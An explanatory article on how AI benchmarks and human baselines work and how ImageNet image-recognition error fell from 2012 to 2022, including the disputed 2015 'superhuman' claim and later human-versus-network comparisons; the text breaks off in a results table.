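# Superhuman game play and image recognition: how AI capability benchmarks shifted from 2012 to 2022

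## Benchmarks, human baselines and where AI stood in 2012

Between 2012 and 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) systems went from misnaming a large share of the objects in ordinary photographs to beating top professionals at Go and poker and scoring near human level on broad tests of English. Researchers tracked this progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Many of the decade's best-known results compared a system's score with a human baseline, meaning the score of particular people who took the test under stated conditions. "Superhuman" means that the system scored above such a baseline. The significance of a superhuman score therefore depends on who those people were and how they took the test.

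### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a typical benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a simple benchmark from the 1990s, the problem is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image of handwriting. Developers may use the training set, which contains images labelled with the right answers, however they like. They then run the finished system on the test set, which contains other images of the same kind, and the score is the share it identifies correctly. Current methods score about 99.87%, so MNIST is saturated, meaning that the leading scores are so close to the highest attainable score that they no longer distinguish one good system from another.

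The test set has to be separate because a system could memorise every training image and still fail on a new one. For N test items, the error rate is

error = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, f(xᵢ) the system's answer, and ℓ equals 0 when answer and label match and 1 when they differ. This average estimates how often the system would err on fresh images from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test items played no part in building the system, if they are independent draws from that source, and if there are enough of them. A system whose true error rate is p will show a measured rate that typically strays from p by about √(p(1−p)/N). At a true error of 15%, that comes to roughly 0.1 percentage points with 100,000 test images and 3.6 points with 100.

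It is hard to keep test items from influencing how a system is built. A team that tries many versions against the same test set and keeps the best one gets a test error that understates the true error, sometimes substantially, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. Competitions guard against this by hiding the answers. In the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in labelling photographs that began in 2010, the organisers released test images without labels and teams sent their predictions to a server for scoring, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

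AI research adopted shared tests partly because its funders could not tell whether it was making progress. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Promises on that scale repeatedly failed, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work, had no agreed way to measure what its money had produced. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the solution to Frederick Jelinek, a speech-recognition researcher at IBM. From the mid-1980s Jelinek promoted what he called the Common Task Framework, in which enrolled competitors use a public training set and a referee scores their entries. With DARPA's sponsorship, the format spread through speech recognition and machine translation.

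Benchmarking has since become almost compulsory. Researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the term "iron rule" for this norm. Commercial pressure also encourages high scores, since a high leaderboard rank is associated with wider commercial adoption, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out.

There is fairly good evidence that image recognition leaderboards measure something beyond the leaderboard itself. Moritz Hardt reports in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that models which rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image datasets, although their accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. But these models all learned from the same data, so the stability of their rankings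 does not show where a person would rank.

### The four choices behind a human baseline

Anyone who sets a human baseline has to decide which people to test, how much practice to give them, what conditions to test them under, and how to score their answers.

Whether a program counts as superhuman depends on which people it is compared with and how they are tested. Suppose a hypothetical program names bird species from photographs and gets 85% right on a test of 500 pictures. Office workers with no practice and five seconds per picture average 62%, so the program is superhuman by a wide margin. The same workers average 76% after a week with labelled photographs, and 82% when they also have a zoom button and no time limit, so the program is still ahead. If the workers are then scored in groups of five, using the most common answer in each group, the human figure rises to 89%. The program is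 now below human level, although its answers are the same. Ornithologists working alone score 96%, so the program would not have been called superhuman if the test had used them.

Benchmarks differ in which humans they compare machines with. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while language researchers have mostly compared their systems with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) draw this contrast in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*. The gap between an ordinary player and the best one can be very large. For Atari video games, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the median world record at about 44 times the usual human baseline, measuring both as points above the score of random play.

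For six of the ten English-language tasks in SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark, crowdworkers saw 30 practice examples and then answered 100 test questions. The human score on these tasks was based on the majority answer of five workers. Voting can raise a score. If five people each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the real gain is smaller. However, the human score of 80% on SuperGLUE's word-meaning task is an average of individual scores, without voting.

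The small samples are also a problem. On SuperGLUE's yes/no reading questions, the human baseline is 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list scored 92.4%. The human figure is based on only 100 questions, so its typical error, by the formula above, is about 3 points, nearly as large as the system's 3.4-point lead.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how test conditions affect human scores. It tested 153 people and 20 AI models on 960 picture-question pairs from ten existing benchmarks. In the main experiment, 120 people chose between two answers; the other 33 answered a smaller set of questions with the original two to five options. With two options, online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question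 first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score, and six beat the second.

Even the higher figure is not an upper limit on what people can do. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large images, and its creators had reported human accuracy of 98.95%. Participants in the most favourable condition scored 60.6% on a sample of the items in a simpler format, quite possibly because a fixed-size picture on a screen hid the details. The gap illustrates the distinction between performance on a test and the competence behind it, which the psychologist Chaz Firestone has drawn and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up.

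Readers of a benchmark paper can seldom check for such effects. Kang and colleagues found that 52 of 101 reports on benchmarks of this type gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to give people and algorithms matching test items and to report how the human scores varied. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

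### Neural networks, supervised learning and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A network for photographs takes in the brightness values of the pixels and produces scores for the possible labels. To train a network, a program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process many times. Networks for images are usually convolutional, which means that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so they can detect a pattern learned in one corner anywhere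 else.

Supervised learning trains a system on examples that come with correct answers. In image recognition, the system labels a photograph, and the training program compares that label with one supplied by a person and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. The system therefore also learns any mistakes people made in labeling. This method needs many labels. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reports that ImageNet's standard training set has over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, with a further 100,000 images for testing. ImageNet's creators relied on crowdworkers to annotate pictures at that scale.

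Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding it through trial and error rather than telling it the right action. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number as reward. Its goal is to maximize the total reward over time, usually in the form r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is difficult because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and an agent that repeats whatever has worked so far may never find something better. Games suit the method well because the score or final result serves as the reward and a computer can easily play millions of rounds.

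### The starting point

Before the autumn of 2012, the best programs for classifying photographs used features that engineers had designed by hand. One of these, SIFT, describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. A program combined many such descriptions into one long list of numbers. Learning from labels happened mainly in the last step, when a comparatively simple classifier drew boundaries between the classes. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's first five guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues report a top-5 error of 28.2% for the 2010 ImageNet winner, a team led by the electronics company NEC, and 25.8% for the 2011 winner, from Xerox's European research centre. AlexNet, the convolutional network presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever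 and Hinton, 2012), learned its features from the pixels instead.

By 2012, computers had long been better at chess than the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and by about 2009 a mobile phone could run a program of champion strength. These programs chose moves by tree search, which explores possible continuations, and judged the resulting positions with rules that drew heavily on human chess knowledge. Another IBM system, Watson, beat two former champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

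The search methods that worked for chess did not work well for Go. Go has 361 possible first moves, compared with 20 in chess, and the number of possible continuations grows too fast to search deeply. There is also no quick way to judge who is ahead. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on whether the group around it will survive. The best programs of 2012 instead judged a position by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins. That year the program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest rank, but only with a handicap of five stones and then of four, placed on the board before play began. Programs still lost to professionals when they played without a handicap.

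*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), published in a journal the following year, introduced a platform of the same name that connects programs to games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The platform was meant to test general competence. Developers were to tune a method on a few games and then run it on others, which applies the split between training and test data to whole games. None of the methods that Bellemare and colleagues tried did well on all the games, and the human player they used for comparison was a beginner.

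The table lists the main milestones of the ten years that followed.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet challenge |
| 2013 | The Arcade Learning Environment appears in journal form |
| February 2015 | DeepMind's DQN plays 49 Atari games at a level comparable to a professional games tester's |
| October 2015 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
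| December 2015 | Microsoft's ResNet wins the ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 3.6% |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go professionals, 4–1 |
| January 2017 | Libratus beats four professionals at two-player no-limit poker |
| October 2017 | DeepMind presents AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only from games against itself |
| 2018 | The language benchmark GLUE appears |
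| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2 |
| July 2019 | Pluribus beats professionals at six-player no-limit poker |
| October 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster rank in the strategy game StarCraft II |
| March 2020 | DeepMind's Agent57 exceeds the usual human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games |
| January 2021 | Microsoft's DeBERTa passes the human baseline on SuperGLUE |
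| May 2022 | DeepMind's Gato plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm with one network |
| November 2022 | Meta's Cicero ranks in the top tenth of an online league for the negotiation game Diplomacy |
| December 2022 | DeepMind publishes DeepNash, which reached the top three on a Stratego site |

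## How image-recognition error fell from 2012 to 2022

The ImageNet challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and its results are the main record of how image recognition improved. After it ended, researchers kept using its photographs but changed the score they reported.

### The contest and its scoring

From 2012 onwards, entrants received 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for checking their work (the validation set) and 100,000 for testing. Each photograph had one correct label, and the 1,000 classes included 120 breeds of dog as well as everyday things such as strawberries. As Russakovsky and colleagues describe, the organisers found pictures by entering each class name into search engines. Crowdworkers then voted on whether each picture contained the object.

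The workers confirmed that a picture contained a strawberry, but nobody listed what else was in it. Suppose that a test photograph with the label "strawberry" also shows an apple, and that a network gives these five answers:

| Guess | Probability |
|---|---|
| Granny Smith apple | 0.46 |
| Strawberry | 0.31 |
| Fig | 0.08 |
| Pomegranate | 0.05 |
| Lemon | 0.03 |

Top-1 scoring counts only the first guess, so this image is scored as an error. Top-5 scoring counts it as correct because "strawberry" is among the five guesses.

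The organisers preferred this lenient rule because "apple" is a reasonable answer to the picture. But a network that cannot distinguish five similar terrier breeds also gets credit for listing all five. Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5%, and one entry in 2014 scored exactly that. In the early contests, top-1 and top-5 error ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

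### The winning errors

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error of 16.4%. Krizhevsky and colleagues also report 15.3% for a version that included two networks trained on additional ImageNet pictures. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, scored 26.2%. AlexNet led by almost ten percentage points, while less than one point separated second place from fourth. The following year, most entrants used convolutional networks.

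*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports the winning error rate in the 2015 contest. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning error rates for 2016 and 2017.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fewer mistakes per 100,000 images than the year before | Share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
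| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2,400 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.42% | 9,400 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4,700 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5,100 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3,100 | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 600 | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 700 | 25% |

The last two columns show the number of mistakes removed and the share removed, but neither measures how much better a network "sees". The number of mistakes fell by far the most in 2012, while the largest percentage reduction came in 2015. Halving an error of 28% to 14% removes 14,000 mistakes per 100,000 images, while halving 5% to 2.5% removes 2,500. Hu and colleagues correctly describe their 2017 result as a relative improvement of about 25%, which amounts to roughly 740 fewer mistakes per 100,000 images. Someone who uses the system will mostly care about the number of mistakes. A researcher may have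 good reason to look at the share, since the remaining images are probably harder.

The yearly error rates are not strictly comparable, because the organisers replaced 321 classes in 2011 and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. The new classes do not explain the 2012 improvement, however, because Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test images, where its top-5 error was 17.0%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner.

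Most of the winning error rates from 2012 on come from averaging the predictions of several networks. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging five reduced it to 16.4%. The list of classes affects the error rate even more. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 classes, a slightly deeper AlexNet had a top-5 error of 40.9%.

### How AlexNet worked

Little in AlexNet was entirely new. Convolutional networks had been recognizing handwritten digits since about 1990. Krizhevsky and colleagues built a much larger one and found ways to train it on over a million photographs.

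The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The program places a filter on one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats. This produces a map of where the image resembles the filter's pattern. A filter needs only 363 weights, whereas a unit connected to the whole image would need 150,528. After training, many filters responded to edges at a particular angle and others to blobs of colour.

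Four more convolutional layers look for patterns in the maps from the layer before. After some of these layers a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. Three further layers, in which every unit is connected to all the outputs of the previous layer, combine the results into one number zₖ for each class. The network turns these numbers into probabilities with

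pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. Training raises the probability of the correct label.

Units in earlier networks usually passed their total input x through a curve such as tanh(x), which levels off for large positive or negative inputs. Where the curve is flat, a small change to a weight has almost no effect on the output, which provides very little information about which way to adjust the weight during training. AlexNet used rectified units, which output max(0, x) and do not level off for positive inputs. In a test, a smaller network reached the same training error six times faster with rectified units than with tanh units.

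The network had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images, so it could easily have memorised them. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of each photograph and varied the colours slightly. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the last three layers with probability one half every time the network processes a training image. Because a unit cannot rely on particular other units being present, it has to learn features that work with many combinations of them. At test time all these units are on, and the program halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

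Training AlexNet required a great deal of arithmetic, so the team used graphics processors, chips built for video games that carry out many multiplications at once. The network did not fit into one processor's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the filters on each of two processors, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took about 90 passes through the images, over five to six days.

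It is hard to say which part of the method mattered most. Removing one of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points, and the colour changes raised it by a little over 1 point. None of the effects the team measured separately comes close to accounting for the ten-point lead over the runner-up. The lead probably came from learning all the features together, on a scale that the other techniques made feasible.

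### Deeper networks and residual connections

The next winners mostly added layers. AlexNet had eight, while GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014, had 22. GoogLeNet applies filters of several sizes to the same input and joins their outputs. Intermediate layers first reduce the number of feature maps, so the extra depth adds little computation. Its error was 6.66%, compared with 7.32% for an Oxford team, and Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that the gap is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test images.

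But adding layers eventually made networks worse. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained two ordinary networks that differed only in depth. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.9%, and the 34-layer network had 28.5%. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so the problem was not that it had memorised them too closely.

This is odd because the deeper network could in principle match the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass their input along unchanged. Training evidently failed to find this solution, or anything as good, even when it ran three times as long. The team also checked for a well-known problem in deep networks, in which the training signal fades on its way back through the layers, and did not find it.

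Their solution was to add a shortcut around every two or three layers. If x is the input to such a block and F(x) is what its layers compute, the block outputs

y = F(x) + x

To leave its input x unchanged, an ordinary block has to learn weights that reproduce x exactly through several non-linear steps. With the shortcut, the weights only have to shrink towards zero, because y = x when F(x) = 0. The layers therefore learn a correction to their input (the "residual") rather than a complete replacement for it.

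| Depth | Top-1 error without shortcuts | Top-1 error with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 layers | 28.5% | 25.0% |

The experiment isolates the effect of the shortcuts, since they add no weights to the network. It is less clear why deep networks without shortcuts are so hard to train. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that these networks improve extremely slowly during training, but left the question open.

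Shortcuts allowed the team to train a 152-layer network that needed less computation than the 16-layer network from Oxford. Alone, it had a top-5 error of 4.5% on the validation images. The averaged predictions of six networks won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57% on the test set, below the best-known human baseline of 5.1%. A 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but it made more test errors than a 110-layer network, probably because it was too large for so little data.

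SENet, the 2017 winner, kept the shortcuts and added a small component that averages each filter's output over the whole image, then uses these averages to strengthen or weaken each filter's output. In a 50-layer network, this required only 0.26% more computation.

### The end of the contest and the move to top-1

The 2017 contest was the last the organisers ran. On 26 July that year, ImageNet (2017) announced that Kaggle, a data-science competition website, would host the challenges from then on. At a closing workshop the same day, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), speakers discussed what computer vision should attempt next, including vision for robots. *New computer vision challenge wants to teach robots to see in 3D* (2017), a news report from that April, had said that a competition in three-dimensional vision would replace the ImageNet contest.

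The contest most likely ended because naming the object in a photograph had become too easy to justify holding it every year. The winner's five guesses per image included the correct label for almost 98 images in 100, an error of 2.25%. Interest may also have been fading. Entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016 and then fell to 115, according to slides by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*.

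Researchers kept testing new networks on ImageNet, but their papers began to emphasize top-1 accuracy, which is 100% minus top-1 error, probably because it left more room for improvement. The 152-layer ResNet had a top-5 error of 4.5% but a top-1 error of 19.4%. Top-1 scoring also allows only one guess, so a network must choose between similar breeds of dog.

The switch had two drawbacks. The photograph of a strawberry and an apple again counts as a mistake if the network names the apple. Papers also usually report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public, so their results lack the contest's safeguard of hidden answers.

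### Larger models and outside data

A single AlexNet had a top-1 accuracy of 59.3%, and the 152-layer ResNet reached 80.6%. Most of the later records came from larger networks first trained on very large collections of other images.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had expected their results to improve with faster processors and bigger datasets, and the slides for their contest entry included the line "More data = good". For a while, the contest results only weakly supported the idea that more data helped. Pretraining a single AlexNet-style network on 15 million ImageNet pictures lowered its top-5 error from 18.2% to 16.6%. In 2014, the organisers opened a separate track for entries that used outside data. The winner's error was 11.4%, much higher than that of GoogLeNet, which used only the data provided.

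The outside datasets then became far larger. In 2018 Facebook trained a network to predict the hashtags on a vast number of Instagram photographs, adapted it to ImageNet's classes, and reached 85.4% accuracy. Google's Vision Transformer reached about 88.6% in 2020. It divides an image into patches and processes them with a transformer, a type of network developed for text. Google first trained it on some 300 million labelled images. When trained on ImageNet alone, it did worse than residual networks of similar size, so its advantage depended heavily on the extra data. A larger version trained on nearly three billion images reached 90.5% in 2021. In May 2022 Google's CoCa, which has 2.1 billion weights, 35 times as many as AlexNet, reached 91.0%.

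These scores are harder to interpret than the contest results. Except in the outside-data tracks, all contest entrants had the same training images, so a lower error mostly reflected a better method. Google's large image collections were private, so other researchers could not repeat the training. A gain might have come from the network, the images or both.

Opinions differed on how much room for improvement was left on ImageNet. The organisers of a 2021 NeurIPS workshop, *ImageNet*, thought models were close to "solving" it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used it as the example of continuous growth, in contrast to benchmarks whose scores had stopped rising. The record was still rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so both descriptions fit.

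In 2023 another Google team reported 91.1%. At this level, the typical sampling error with 50,000 images is about 0.13 points, so a gain of 0.1 is weak evidence that one network is better than another. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition in 2026. It also reports that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong. A network that never gave a wrong label would therefore score at most about 88%, and any network that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong labels.

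## Whether machines passed human level at recognising images

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, compared with 5.1% for humans. The human figure came from one person. Other researchers later tested more people, collected new photographs and relabelled the old ones. Their results suggest that machines passed human level later than February 2015, and in a narrower sense than the famous claim implies.

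### The 5.1% baseline

To measure how well people do at the ImageNet task, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph next to a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each. Annotators could scroll through or search the list, then chose up to five classes, under the same top-5 rule as the networks.

People without practice found labelling the images extremely hard, mainly because they did not know which classes, such as "hair slide", were on the list. The team therefore relied on two annotators, A1 and A2, who had studied the classes. They labelled about one image a minute, although an image of a dog could take several minutes.

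| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Images only the human got right | 72 | 8 |
| Images only GoogLeNet got right | 46 | 24 |
| Images both got wrong | 30 | 7 |

GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, lost to A1 and easily beat A2. The "human-level" figure that later papers quote is A1's score.

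A1's lead over GoogLeNet was probably real. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 2.2% probability of a lead this large arising by chance, but their test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different images. Because A1 and GoogLeNet labelled the same images, a better test uses only the 118 that exactly one of them got right. A1 got 72 of these right and GoogLeNet got 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to A1 would occur about once in a hundred times.

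The two annotators had 204 images in common. Both were right on 174, only A1 on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. Counting an image as correct if either annotator was right lowers the human error to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This estimate is "optimistic", as Russakovsky and colleagues say, because nobody had to decide which annotator to trust, and two lists of five labels allow up to ten guesses. But their mistakes overlapped very little, so the two annotators would probably have done better by discussing each image than either did alone.

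### What people and GoogLeNet got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues also went through the mistakes on A1's 1,500 images by hand. The table shows the main causes they identified.

| Cause | A1 (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Annotator did not think of the class | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
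| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that distorts the colours | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |

About two thirds of A1's mistakes came from not knowing the classes well enough. GoogLeNet had trained on 732 to 1,300 pictures of each class, while A1 had 13 examples. If all 13 dogs under "Kelpie" are black, an annotator may well reject a brown one. A1 got 18 images wrong by not considering the correct class. Without those mistakes, the human error would have been 3.9%.

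GoogLeNet more often failed to recognise what was in the picture. It missed an ant on a flower stem and the sunglasses on a standing person. People are good at such cases because they use the rest of the scene. For example, they can guess that a few feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill. Small objects, filters and likenesses together caused 41 of GoogLeNet's mistakes and none of A1's.

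This makes it hard to treat the two error rates as measures of the same skill. More study would have prevented most of A1's mistakes without much improving how well A1 could see.

### The claim of February 2015

The team that reported 4.94% went on to build ResNet later that year. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, made two changes to earlier networks. An ordinary rectified unit outputs zero for every negative input. Theirs computes

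f(y) = max(0, y) + a × min(0, y)

where y is the unit's total input and training adjusts the slope a along with the weights. The other change concerns the random weights with which training begins. Rectified units wipe out about half of the signal they receive, so in a deep network the signal can fade away from layer to layer. For a unit with n inputs, the team drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), which keeps the signal at roughly the same strength throughout. A 30-layer network learned with this rule and made no progress with an older one.

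The 4.94% error came from averaging the predictions of six networks on all 100,000 test images. The best single network had a 5.71% error on the validation images, worse than A1's score.

A1's score is an estimate from 1,500 images, with a standard error of about 0.57 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. A1 made 76 mistakes, and an error of 4.94% on 1,500 images would mean 74. A difference of two images is no evidence that the networks were better. The interval also covers only the chance in which images A1 happened to get. It doesn't cover the choice of person, which mattered far more, since A2 made more than twice as many mistakes per image.

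Although He and colleagues subtitled their paper "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", they wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that their system still made mistakes in cases that people would find trivial. It got every test image right in 113 classes, but missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. In Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel quotes team member Jian Sun as saying that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow, while computers are imperfect at it, but that computers do better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

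The narrow claim, that networks had overtaken one annotator, A1, at this task, was almost certainly true by December 2015. A set of ResNet networks had by then reached an error rate of 3.57%, which is below the whole interval for A1.

### New photographs

By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same validation photographs for seven years, and some of the high scores might have come from choosing designs that happened to suit those photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this with ImageNetV2, a new test set that Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built by following the original procedure. Top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images.

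Repeated use of the old images does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. If it did, the newest networks should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to tune them to those images. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with more than one point on the new ones. The progress was real, but the level of the scores depended on the particular photographs, which makes it hard to compare a network with a fixed human figure.

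The new images may have been harder. Recht and colleagues tried to match them to the old ones by how often crowdworkers accepted the label. But with only a few workers per image, some poor images get a high acceptance rate by luck, and matching on that rate lets them into the new set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again and corrected for this effect. The correction left about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

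Label errors also account for part of the drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of 10,000 ImageNetV2 images are mislabelled.

### Five trained people

If the new photographs are harder or have worse labels, people should also score lower on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five people on both sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*.

Shankar and colleagues first replaced the scoring rule, because top-1 is too strict for pictures with several objects and top-5 is too lenient when classes are similar. They allowed a single guess and counted it as correct if it matched anything in the picture, a score they call multi-label accuracy. To find the valid labels, three of them reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 images. For a typical network, multi-label accuracy was about 9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7 points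 lower than top-5.

All five people had co-written the paper, and they trained to overcome the weaknesses that A1 and A2 had shown. They practised on sets of images of terriers, monkeys and insects, took advice from a dog-show judge, and wrote a guide of about 400 pages on how to distinguish similar classes. During the test they could consult this guide and 100 example pictures per class. Each person labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order, which took a median of 36 hours.

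The best network in the comparison was first trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The table gives multi-label accuracy. "Objects" means the 590 classes that are not living things.

| | Old images | New images | Old images, objects | New images, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 50 layers | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Lowest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
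| Median person | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Highest of the five people | 97.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

On the old images, the median person led the best network by 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000, which is a tie. On the new images, the lead was 5.2 points. Each person's scores on the two sets were within 1 point of each other, while every network lost at least 5 points. The correction by Engstrom and colleagues explains why the new images were less typical. The result still stands, because the less typical images were harder for networks but made almost no difference to trained people who had time to look at them.

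All five people beat the best network on images of objects in both sets. They were still weakest on animals. Nine of the ten images that all five people got wrong showed dogs. Of the 27 images that all 72 networks got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

This experiment is also the most direct test of the 2015 claim. Shankar and colleagues reported that their five labellers scored 3 to 9 points above the accuracy networks had reached in early 2015, so people with enough practice were still clearly better when networks had supposedly passed them.

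One reason for caution is that the test takers also helped decide which answers were right. Another is that three of them had seen the images before, though the median score on both sets belongs to a participant who had not. A bigger limitation is that very few people would ever prepare this thoroughly, so the results are weak evidence of how the average person would do.

### The networks of 2022

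Two years later, Google researchers Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 mistakes that a network with 3 billion weights made on 20,000 of the old validation images, according to the labels of Shankar and colleagues. Five reviewers looked at all of them and judged that 298 (44%) were correct, unclear or the fault of a bad label. The paper's title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the network called "bagel". In another case, the network called an ordinary-looking yellow car a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the network was right.

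They judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be "major", meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the network labelled a piece of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

Vasudevan and colleagues used the corrected labels to compare the best of the five people with Greedy Soups, a leading 2022 network, on the 1,000 old images from the human test.

| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
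|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

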